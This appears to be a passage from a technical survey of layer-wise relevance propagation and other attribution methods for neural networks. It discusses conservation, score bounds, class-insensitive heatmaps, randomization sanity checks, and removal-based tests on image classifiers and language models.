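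Whether earlier methods violated conservation here depends on which relevance the total includes. Ali and colleagues treated the sum of the token and position vectors as the input in their test, so their total included the relevance assigned to position.

Many newer language models, including Llama, encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. A rotation multiplies a vector by a matrix, so Bakish and colleagues apply the rule for products and assign half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. They keep a separate position score for every layer. They prove that their rules for these models conserve relevance, but their final score for a token adds up only the positive parts. A token with parts of 5 and −2 gets a score of 5, so the final scores can add up to more than the output.

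Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, treat the weights as inputs too. They want to find the weights that matter for a task a model has already learned, so that training on a new task changes those weights less. They split the relevance of each contribution a_i w_ij equally between the activation and the weight. In the example network, the weights into the output receive a total of 3.5, the weights into the hidden units receive a total of 1.75, and x1 and x2 receive 1 and 0.75. These scores add up to 7, but x1 and x2 have a quarter of the relevance that LRP-0 gives them. Each additional layer of weights would halve their share again.

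### How large can individual scores become?

Conservation fixes only the sum of the scores, so a total of 7 could come from scores of 7,000 and −6,993. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) calculates how large the scores can get under different rules.

The chain rule multiplies the weights of successive layers, so the length of a ReLU network's gradient is at most the product of the layers' weight norms. A layer's weight norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. Large weights can make the gradient very large. Multiplying every weight of the example network by 10 changes the gradient from (1, 3) to (100, 300).

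The z⁺-rule distributes relevance in proportion, so a common factor in the weights cancels. If the backward pass starts with 1, the scores are (0.8, 0.2) both before and after the weights are scaled. But LRP normally starts with the output score, which rises from 7 to 700, so the relevances rise from (5.6, 1.4) to (560, 140). The bounds by Binder and colleagues assume that the backward pass starts with non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so the bounds limit each input's share of the output, not its relevance in points.

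The αβ-rule allows larger shares because a unit with a relevance of 1 can send out 1 + β in positive messages and −β in negative ones. The sum of absolute relevances can thus grow by a factor of 1 + 2β in every layer. For a network with n layers of weights, Binder and colleagues prove that the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores is at most:

2^(n−1) · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)^(n−1)

This bound holds for β above zero. For β = 0 (the z⁺-rule), the gap is at most 1 at any depth. Neither bound depends on the weights, but the first depends strongly on depth. With β = 1 and ten layers, it is 786,432. This is the worst case, and actual scores may be far smaller.

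The bound for the γ-rule also grows with depth. It applies only if γ is large enough that the total negative contribution to a unit is smaller in magnitude than √γ times the total positive contribution, so the weights still matter indirectly. LRP-0 has no such bound because its denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Binder and colleagues developed these bounds to study averages over altered copies of an image, as in SmoothGrad. The error of such an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, for both gradients and LRP. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of copies sufficient for a given precision grows with the square of the range of the scores, so a method with a tenth of the range would need a hundredth of the copies for the same guarantee.

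This was tested on 1,000 ImageNet images by averaging the maps from two separate sets of 25 noisy copies and measuring the distance between the averages. The table divides the median distance for the squared gradient by the median distance for LRP, so numbers above 1 favour LRP.

| Network | β = 0, raw scores | β = 1, raw scores | β = 0, rescaled | β = 1, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 447 | 69 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
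| EfficientNet-V2-S | 2,378 | 726 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 14,156 | 1,945 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

For the rescaled figures, Binder and colleagues first scaled the averages to the same length. This removes most of LRP's advantage, so the huge raw figures mainly reflect the size of the squared gradients. The z⁺-rule still converges noticeably faster, but the αβ-rule with β = 1 has little or no advantage at this number of copies. The theory doesn't cover the rescaled comparison.

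The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that heatmaps identify influential pixels less well when β is too high or γ is too low. The paper's bounds are also loose or do not apply at those settings.

### A correct total with a useless explanation

Giving each of n inputs a score of f/n conserves the total. In the example network this gives (3.5, 3.5), whatever the weights are and however the two inputs affect the output. Checking conservation at every layer doesn't rule out these scores, because the flat rule, applied throughout a fully connected network, conserves relevance at each unit and still produces them. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, conservation at the input provides one equation for 150,528 unknown scores.

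Even a sensible rule for each step can leave the answer open. You and colleagues use the product 2·3·4 = 24 to show this. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two, and halving the relevance at each multiplication gives different scores:

| Calculation | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2·3)·4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2·(3·4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

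The last row applies AttnLRP's rule for three factors. Every row adds up to 24, and the function is the same in each case. You et al. found the same effect in a small attention network without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits. Multiplying the network's queries, keys and values in either order gives the same output, but the two orders produced LRP scores that were not fully correlated.

Setting any one of the three numbers to zero would lower the product from 24 to 0. Scores equal to these effects would be (24, 24, 24), the same scores that gradient times input gives, and they would add up to 72. When inputs interact, a method generally cannot both conserve the output and give each input a score equal to the full effect of removing it. To conserve the output, the method must divide the joint effect among the inputs according to some convention.

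That convention affects practical uses of the totals. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) use AttnLRP on models that answer questions about images or sound, adding up the relevance of all text tokens and of all image or audio tokens. The text tokens dominated, and the imbalance tended to be largest when the model answered wrongly. They then adjusted the model's keys and values during each answer to shift relevance toward the image or sound. On a test that asks whether an object is present in a photograph, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%.

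The improvement shows that the relevance totals carry useful information, but they do not measure a fixed division between text and image. If a word in the question directs attention to part of an image, the rule by Ali and colleagues gives the word no relevance for its query, while AttnLRP gives the query a share. The balance between text and image can therefore change with the rule even if the model does not change.

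### Does deep Taylor decomposition justify the rules?

Deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind the z^B-rule, gives a reason to choose one division of relevance over another. It derives the messages from a linear approximation around a reference point. In the example network, the reference point for h1 is (1, 1), where h1 just turns off. The actual input has the same x2 but an x1 that is 3 higher, so all of h1's relevance goes to x1, as under the z⁺-rule. For h2, the reference point (0, 0) gives a split of 4 to 1, which also matches the z⁺-rule.

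Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the theory constrains the explanation too little. In their analysis, the theory reduces to gradient times input if the reference points stay fixed when the input changes slightly. If the reference points move with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any explanation.

Suppose the message along a single connection to a unit with activation a is c·(a − ã), where ã is the reference point and c is a constant. In the theory, continuing to the layer below requires the slope of this message with respect to a, which depends on how ã is chosen to vary with a. If ã is fixed, the slope is c, the ordinary derivative. If ã is always a quarter of a, the slope is 0.75c, and if ã is −a, the slope is 2c.

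Sixt and Landgraf also found that the reference points in actual networks lie in a different linear region from the input. A different set of ReLUs is active there, so a linear approximation around the reference point may not describe the network at the input.

AttnLRP's derivation shows how much freedom the theory leaves. Achtibat and colleagues assume a constant reference point to simplify the equations, but they choose a different one for each type of layer. They use the actual input for the softmax but zero for normalization, where the constant term at the actual input would absorb almost all of the relevance. The approximation around zero describes the layer very poorly. For RMSNorm at (3, 4) with δ = 0.000001, it gives a first output of 3,000, but the actual output is 0.85. The rule still conserves total relevance because the approximation attributes this output to a single coordinate,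 which receives all of its relevance after the correction for the constant term.

The case for such rules rests mainly on how well they work. Achtibat and colleagues hold that a faithful decomposition should approximate the original function as closely as possible, and they cite their experiments, which remove tokens in order of relevance, as evidence that the simplified normalization rule is faithful. This argument supports the rule but does not show that it is the only one the theory allows. Binder and colleagues report that LRP explanations have been consistently faithful across several kinds of networks, but they think the reasons are not well enough understood.

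## Can a relevance map ignore the class it is meant to explain?

Yes, a deep network's relevance map can look almost the same for every class when every layer uses only positive contributions, even if relevance is conserved from layer to layer. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) applied the z⁺-rule to VGG-16 and explained the same photograph for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". After rescaling, the scores in the two maps differed by a total of only 0.000371.

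### Why the starting class fades

The fractions v_ij for one layer form a matrix in which column j shows how unit j divides its relevance among the units below. Passing relevance through several layers multiplies these matrices. Under the z⁺-rule, the matrices have no negative entries.

Suppose every layer has two units. The first sends 0.8 of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 0.2 to the second. The second sends 0.4 to the first unit below and 0.6 to the second. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another starts with all of it on the second.

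| Layers passed | Scores for class A | Scores for class B | Difference in the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) | 0.064 |
| 4 | (0.675, 0.325) | (0.650, 0.350) | 0.026 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.4, and both classes approach (2/3, 1/3). The two columns can be drawn as arrows that enclose a wedge. Another layer replaces each arrow with a weighted average of the two, which lies inside the wedge, so the wedge narrows. In the limit all columns point in the same direction, and the product has rank one. It then maps every starting vector to the same pattern, up to scale and sign. As a result, the last layer, which distinguishes the classes, has almost no influence on a rescaled heatmap.

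Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite product of non-negative matrices that approach a limit, as long as the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The second condition matters for convolutions because a 1 × 1 convolution handles each image position separately, so relevance converges within each position but doesn't mix between positions. Overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions do mix positions, though more slowly than fully connected layers. The theorem doesn't determine how closely a network with 16 layers converges. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like those of VGG-16, the product's columns became parallel, to within rounding error, after seven multiplications.

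With negative entries, the columns can leave the wedge. For example, the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also conserve relevance, but the difference between the classes doubles in each layer, and after four layers the scores are (8.5, −7.5) and (−7.5, 8.5). The gradient multiplies signed weights and LRP-0 multiplies signed fractions, so the theorem applies to neither method.

However, signed fractions alone don't guarantee that the map still depends on the class. In the example network, the LRP-0 fractions of h1 and h2 are (4/3, −1/3) and (4/5, 1/5). A deeper network that repeated them would shrink the difference to 8/15 of its size in every layer, so whether a signed rule converges has to be measured.

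### Which methods converge in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network on 200 validation images. They first compared each image's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical. They then replaced the relevance in an upper layer with random vectors, passed these down, and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which equals 1 if they point in the same direction.

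The maps of the converging methods had an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified backward pass in the study except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. The methods that failed include:

- the z⁺-rule, and with it Excitation Backprop and deep Taylor decomposition
- the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, despite its negative entries
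- deconvolution, guided backpropagation and RectGrad, a stricter relative of guided backpropagation
- PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which estimate from the training data which part of a layer's input is signal

For the z⁺-rule, the median similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. Raising the αβ-rule to α = 5 and β = 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier. DeepLIFT keeps separate positive and negative scores but lets each influence the other as they pass through a layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their view that convergence depends on how a method handles signs.

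Khakzar and colleagues found the same division in their 2020 paper. For each image, they correlated VGG-16's maps for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. They also played a "pointing game" on images with several kinds of object, counting how often the map's highest-scoring pixel lay on the right object. In a restricted version, they used the top class's map for every object, which does not lower the score of a method that ignores the class.

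| Method | Correlation between classes | Pointing game | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| LRP-0 | 0.59 | 51.1% | 44.2% |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.99 | 50.6% | 50.0% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 | 48.7% | 47.5% |

The gradient and LRP-0 lose only about seven points, so a large part of their maps is also common to all classes. Khakzar and colleagues say that even the gradient maps looked insensitive to the class for many images.

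Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) described the problem in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* before anyone had proved it. They applied the z⁺-rule to a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, and the map highlighted both animals whichever one they asked about. They blamed the ReLUs and max-pooling, because the same units are active for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the gradient is a good counterexample because it passes through the same ReLUs and pooling units, but its maps change more between classes. Sixt and colleagues suspect that the fault went unnoticed for so long because standard image collections mostly show one object per picture. A map of the only object looks right for the correct class even if it would be the same for any other.

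### Replacing the trained weights

A related test changes the network instead of the class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If a map stays the same, it cannot depend on what those layers had learned. The researchers also randomized single layers, and trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels.

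The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were randomized. The corrected maps change when those layers are randomized, but they still don't respond to randomizing the last layer.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains this failure. In a network with random weights, the filters of the first layer average to zero. But the filters that are active for a given image patch all resemble it slightly, so their average does too. Guided backpropagation adds up active filters with positive signals only, which redraws the patch. Together, the patches approximately restore the image, whatever the class. The gradient adds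 the same filters with both positive and negative signals, which cancel and leave noise.

Trained filters respond mainly to edges and other patterns, so guided backpropagation through them restores only part of the image. Randomizing VGG-16's fully connected layers hardly changed the guided backpropagation maps. Nie and colleagues also imperceptibly altered a picture of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

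### How absolute values change the result

Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient times input, which equals LRP-0 in ReLU networks, but did not test other forms of LRP. When they took absolute values, the rank correlation between maps from the original and randomized networks stayed high, and the bird in one photograph remained recognisable after they had randomized several blocks of layers. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers if they kept the signs.

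To see why, suppose four pixels have values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and every derivative is 1 or −1. The original scores might be (8, −4, 2, −1) and the randomized ones (−8, −4, 2, 1). The absolute values are identical, so their rank correlation is 1. The signed scores have a rank correlation of −0.2, and the average over all possible patterns of random signs is 0. Bright pixels get large absolute scores from any such gradient, so the change in the gradient shows up only in the signs.

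In a reply, Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly made this point about Integrated Gradients, which fails the test with absolute values and passes it with signed ones. For the z⁺-rule, however, a signed comparison can count a map as completely changed when its pattern is the same. This is because a random last layer sometimes makes the output negative, which reverses every sign in the map. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher similarity.

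The test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, again with absolute correlations.

### What should survive randomization?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by this test. Several of them had helped to develop LRP. Their first objection is that noise gets the best scores. For two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

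(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random dots have a covariance of zero, which makes this factor almost zero. A method that produced random dots would therefore pass with top marks. Rank correlation and squared distance have the same weakness. Shattered gradients resemble noise, so some of the gradient's success in the test may come from its noise and not from its sensitivity to the weights.

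The second objection is that a good explanation shouldn't change completely when the top layers are randomized, because the lower layers stay the same. If a pixel doesn't affect the output of the lower layers, it can't affect any layer above them. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five different seeds. Plain areas such as a lake surface and grass had little relevance both before and after randomization.

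Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose ten activations are at least five times as large as ten others, and the layer above gets random weights centred on zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the small ones have at most about a 6% chance of matching or exceeding it.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. Randomizing one layer near the top of ResNet-34 left the 1,000 class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map also changed little, which Binder and colleagues consider correct because the network's output was still similar.

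The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared networks trained on different labels with a random network. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, stayed closer to the original test and found that the maps from DeepLIFT and all methods with an unmodified gradient changed when the weights were randomized.

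Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they would use the randomization test only to check for any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. That limit is fair, but it doesn't excuse the z⁺-rule's poor result when maps for different classes are compared, because the maps for the cat and the spaniel come from the same weights. Shared lower layers can explain why both maps ignore the background, but not why a map for "zebra" highlights an elephant.

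### Different rules in different layers

The usual mixture of rules restores part of the lost information because it applies LRP-0 or LRP-ε near the output, which keeps the signs that can separate the classes.

If a signed top layer produces (1.5, −0.5) for one class and (−0.5, 1.5) for another, and the relevance then passes through the four positive layers from the first example, the results are (0.688, 0.312) and (0.637, 0.363). The signed layer increases the final difference between the classes from 0.026 to 0.051, but the positive layers still shrink the difference they receive.

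Sixt and colleagues tested this mixture with α = 1 and α = 2 in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the maps responded to random weights, but mostly whole regions became stronger or weaker while the fine detail within each region stayed the same. They measured convergence beginning at the layer where the αβ-rule takes over. This fits the theory, because convolutions mix positions slowly and the class can still determine which part of the image stands out.

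The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network has only one fully connected layer, and an averaging step below it sends the same signal to every position of the last feature maps. These maps are only 7 × 7, so a few 3 × 3 convolutions mix all the positions.

A mixture of rules that moves gradually toward LRP-0 preserves more of the relevance signs. Binder and colleagues used one for their VGG-16 maps, with γ falling from 1 near the input to 0.01 in the upper convolutional layers, and LRP-0 above them. Many structures, including facial features and the outline of a fish, still remained visible after randomization, though they could change from positive to negative.

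### Subtracting the other classes

If the maps for all classes share a large common part, subtracting one map from another should remove it. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in a contrastive version of Excitation Backprop. For an output unit such as "elephant", they add an imaginary "non-elephant" unit with the opposite weights, subtract its map from the "elephant" map and set negative results to zero.

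In the example network at x = (4, 1), the ordinary random walk moves from the output to h2, and the walk with reversed weights moves to h1. Subtracting the second walk from the first gives h2 a value of 1 and h1 a value of −1. Unit h2 passes 0.8 to x1 and 0.2 to x2, and h1 passes its entire −1 to x1. The inputs therefore receive −0.2 and 0.2, and the negative value is set to 0. The subtraction has moved x2 from below x1 in the ranking to above it.

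Contrastive LRP, by Gu and colleagues, has two versions. The first uses the same reversed weights, while the second subtracts the relevance of the other classes. To do this, it assigns the target class its score z_t and each of the other N − 1 classes −z_t/(N − 1), then applies the z⁺-rule as usual. In the photographs of zebras and elephants, both versions highlighted only the target animal.

The subtraction works because the starting values add up to zero. The z⁺-rule weights the common pattern by the total starting relevance, so the pattern vanishes and only the differences remain. In the two-unit example, starting values of (1, −1) become about (0.026, −0.026) after four layers. Rescaling makes this small remainder visible, but each further layer shrinks it. Sixt and colleagues therefore accept that contrastive methods increase sensitivity to the class, but say that these methods do not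 solve the convergence itself.

Gu and colleagues also covered a 9 × 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel in 50,000 images and measured the fall in the correct class's activation. On VGG-16, the average fall was 0.371 for ordinary LRP, and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. It was 0.448 for guided backpropagation, although that method's maps hardly depend on the class. A large fall is therefore not evidence that a map is specific to its class.

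Contrastive LRP treats all rival classes equally, which is crude. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) weights them by probability. The method's starting values are the derivatives of the target's probability p_t with respect to the class scores, which are p_t(1 − p_t) for the target and −p_t·p_n for each rival n. If a network with 1,000 classes gives the target a probability of 0.6 and one rival 0.3, that rival receives 75% of the total penalty, compared with 0.1% under contrastive LRP.

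In their examples, this almost completely removed a spider from the map for "spider web". It worked poorly when the target filled the whole image or was so minor that the rival classes overwhelmed it.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, calculate a map for every class, using either gradient times input or LRP, and compare the scores at each pixel. They keep a positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. With random weights, each of k classes is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so about 1/k of the pixels keep their scores and the map is almost blank. This passes the randomization test, but random weights would produce a nearly blank map however the original method had distributed its scores.

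## Which method better predicts the effect of removing something?

In tests that remove parts of an image, relevance predicts the effect better than the size of the gradient does. Its advantage over gradient times input varies much more. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 gives the same scores as gradient times input, so it has no advantage, but in some language models LRP has a very large advantage. Removing something is a large change, so it tests contribution more directly than it tests local sensitivity.

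Neither method has to be right about removal, however. In the example network at x = (4, 1), setting inputs to zero has these effects:

| Set to zero | Actual fall in output | Absolute gradient | LRP-0 | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5.6 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Both | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

LRP-0 overestimates the effect of removing x1 because the removal turns on h3, which adds 4 to the output. LRP-0 is exact for x2, whose removal doesn't switch any unit on or off. The gradient matches the effect of removing either input alone, but only by coincidence, since at (8, 2) the removal effects double to 2 and 6 while the gradient is still (1, 3).

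### Replacing image regions with noise

Samek and colleagues ran the first large removal test in their 2015 evaluation. They divided each image into 9 × 9 pixel regions, ranked the regions by their heatmap scores, and replaced them one after another with random colours. They recorded how far the class score had fallen after each of 100 steps, which together replaced 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the replacement ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

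Their measure is the average fall over all steps, including the start:

(1/(L + 1)) · Σ_k [f(original image) − f(image after k steps)]

Here k runs from 0 to L, the number of steps. If a score of 10 falls to 8 and then 7, the result is (0 + 2 + 3)/3 = 1.67. Replacing the same two regions in the other order might give scores of 10, 9 and 7 and a result of 1.33. A heatmap therefore gets a higher result when it ranks the regions whose replacement lowers the score most first, and the exact values it assigns to regions matter only because they set this order.

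LRP did best on all three collections, with LRP-ε slightly ahead of the αβ-rule. Deconvolution came second and gradient sensitivity last. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the sensitivity ranking did worse than a random one. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which was trained on a different collection, MIT Places. They suggest that derivatives are unreliable in parts of the input space not covered by training. The same classifier's sensitivity maps beat random order on MIT Places images, at least in the early steps, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

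All five researchers had also helped to invent LRP. They point out that the test does not use conservation, so it has no built-in bias towards their method. They even consider the set-up slightly unfavourable to LRP, because a classifier with many classes is not most uncertain when its output is zero. But the test does suit the question that LRP addresses. For example, random colours on a patch of empty street are unlikely to produce the scooter-like shapes to which the gradient is sensitive there.

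The comparison also leaves out gradient times input. The sensitivity maps used only the size of the derivative and did not multiply it by the pixel values. In a ReLU network, LRP-ε with a small ε gives nearly the same scores as gradient times input, so some of LRP's lead may come from multiplying by the input. In VGG-16 experiments by Lim and colleagues, gradient times input beat the absolute gradient on both insertion and deletion, which is consistent with this explanation.

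### Removing random sets of inputs

Ancona and colleagues made the comparison missing from the 2015 evaluation by testing gradient times input against LRP-ε, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They did not include absolute gradients. Occlusion sets one input at a time to zero and measures the change in the output.

Their test checks whether the scores of a set of inputs add up to the effect of removing the whole set. An explanation satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n inputs:

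Σ_{i in S} R_i = f(x) − f(x with the inputs in S set to zero)

In the example network, LRP-0 satisfies this condition for n = 2 but not for n = 1. Occlusion satisfies it for n = 1 but not for n = 2, because its scores of 1 and 3 are correct for single inputs but add up to only 4. Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the network behaves linearly, none of the five methods can satisfy the condition for every n, since one score per input can't describe how the inputs interact.

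Real networks do not meet the exact condition, so the researchers measured a correlation instead. For each example and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n inputs and compared the summed scores with the actual changes in output when those inputs were removed. They averaged the correlations across a thousand examples per data set and raised n from one to about 80% of the inputs. The networks included small digit classifiers with four different activation functions, the image classifier Inception V3, and two models trained on film reviews.

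Occlusion best predicted the effect of removing small sets of inputs, but its correlation with the effect fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were better suited to large sets. For example, when a digit classifier with sigmoids was given an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients highlighted the blank centre of the digit. Occlusion didn't, because any one blank pixel matters little when its neighbours are also blank. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect.

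In ReLU networks, LRP-ε and gradient times input performed equally well because the two methods are provably equal there. LRP-ε failed in networks with sigmoid and softplus activations. In a fully connected digit classifier with tanh, gradient times input came closer to occlusion than LRP and the other backward methods did. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer LRP-ε to gradient times input in the networks it covers. It doesn't test the z⁺-rule. That rule gives no negative scores when the output is positive, so it would do badly wherever removing an input raises the output.

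On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether removing something would raise or lower the output. One of the film review models was close enough to linear that every method reached almost the maximum correlation.

### A test that leaves the image intact

Setting pixels to zero or to random colours creates images unlike any in the training data, so the network's output may change partly because the altered image is unfamiliar. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* avoids this problem by using a task in which the relevant part of the image is known in advance. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. A good heatmap for this question should highlight the sphere.

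The benchmark has 10,000 pictures with 3 to 10 objects each. For 39,761 simple questions, one object is enough to find the answer. Another 100,000 questions involve counting, comparisons or positions, so several objects can be relevant. For these, the benchmark offers alternative outlines, ranging from only the objects that the question singles out to every object considered in finding the answer. The background is the same plain grey surface in every picture, so it gives no clue to the answer.

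The benchmark measures both the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the relevant objects and the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie there. If an object covers 500 pixels and 400 of the 500 highest-scoring pixels lie on it, the heatmap's rank accuracy is 0.8. A method only needs to find the sphere to do well, not predict how far the answer's score would fall if the sphere disappeared. Scores that were all ten times too large would give the same results.

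The benchmark takes the correct location from the logic of the question rather than from the network, which assumes that the network uses only the objects the question requires. This is reasonable for an accurate network, but the network might also use other objects, for example to rule them out, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would lose points. The benchmark includes the gradient with and without multiplication by the input, and in plain and squared form, so it separates effects that the 2015 evaluation combined. Two of its three authors, Leila Arras and Wojciech Samek, have long worked on LRP.

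### Swapping activations inside a language model

Researchers who study the internals of language models often replace an activation instead of removing it. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. This gives the true effect of the swap, but it requires a separate run for every component.

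Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation in second run − activation in first run) · derivative

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the derivative with the corresponding factor from LRP, a unit's relevance divided by its activation. The amount of computation stays the same. The method uses LRP-0 for linear layers and the usual transformer rules for normalization, activation functions and products, but no special rule for attention. It is an ordinary gradient calculation with a few altered factors. The LRP and derivative estimates both keep their signs and multiply by a difference in activation, so the comparison does not test the size of the gradient alone.

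The test used 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to Anna." The second sentence of each pair swaps the roles of the two names, and the output is the difference between the two names' scores. The table shows how strongly each estimate correlated with the true effect for four of the eight models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching (RelP) second. The residual stream is the running set of activations to which every layer adds its output. The fully connected layers sit between the attention layers of a transformer.

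| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Fully connected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP predicted the effect of removal better than the gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. The gradient did better only for the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. For the fully connected layers of GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimate was useless, while RelP was nearly perfect.

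Normalization probably explains part of the difference. The function x1 / √(x1² + x2²) equals 0.6 at (3, 4). Replacing x1 with −3 leaves the vector's length at 5 and lowers the value by 1.2, to −0.6. The derivative with respect to x1 is 0.128, which predicts a fall of only 0.77. LRP holds the length constant, which gives a factor of 1/5 and predicts the fall exactly. A swap between two similar sentences may also change the direction of the activations while leaving their length roughly unchanged. If the swap changes the length, LRP can be less accurate than the gradient. For example, replacing (3, 4) with (6, 8) doesn't change the value, as the gradient correctly predicts, but LRP predicts a rise of 0.6.

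The evidence comes from one task with three sentence templates, and RelP's correlations were lowest for Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true effect would still have a correlation of 1. The lead researchers work in Berlin, where much of LRP was developed, but their coauthor Neel Nanda introduced attribution patching, the method RelP outperformed.

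In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues looked for the features that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to match verbs to their subjects. They kept the highest-scoring features, replaced the others with their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. RelP did about as well as Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps. About 100 features accounted for most of the performance. Jafari and colleagues did not test plain attribution patching in this experiment.

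Other researchers have begun to use RelP. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to score model components in the opposite direction, by estimating the effect of restoring their original activations in a run on an altered prompt.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) selects neurons by relevance and then switches them off, with mixed results. Switching off the neurons selected as important for Vietnamese in LLaMA2-7B lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2% to 22.3%, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 36.0%. For Chinese, however, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 34.7% to 33.1%, while switching off random ones lowered it further, to 31.7%. The experiment has no gradient baseline, so it can't show whether selecting neurons by gradient would have worked better.

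### Leaving out one token

You et al., who are not among LRP's developers, compare relevance scores with the effect of hiding one token at a time. This leave-one-out score depends only on the function the model computes, while LRP scores can also depend on the order of multiplication. In their small attention network without a softmax, the AttnLRP scores for the two orders correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out scores. Integrated Gradients gave the same scores for both orders, but they correlated at −0.37 with the leave-one-out scores, so a method that doesn't depend on the order can still predict the effect of removal badly.

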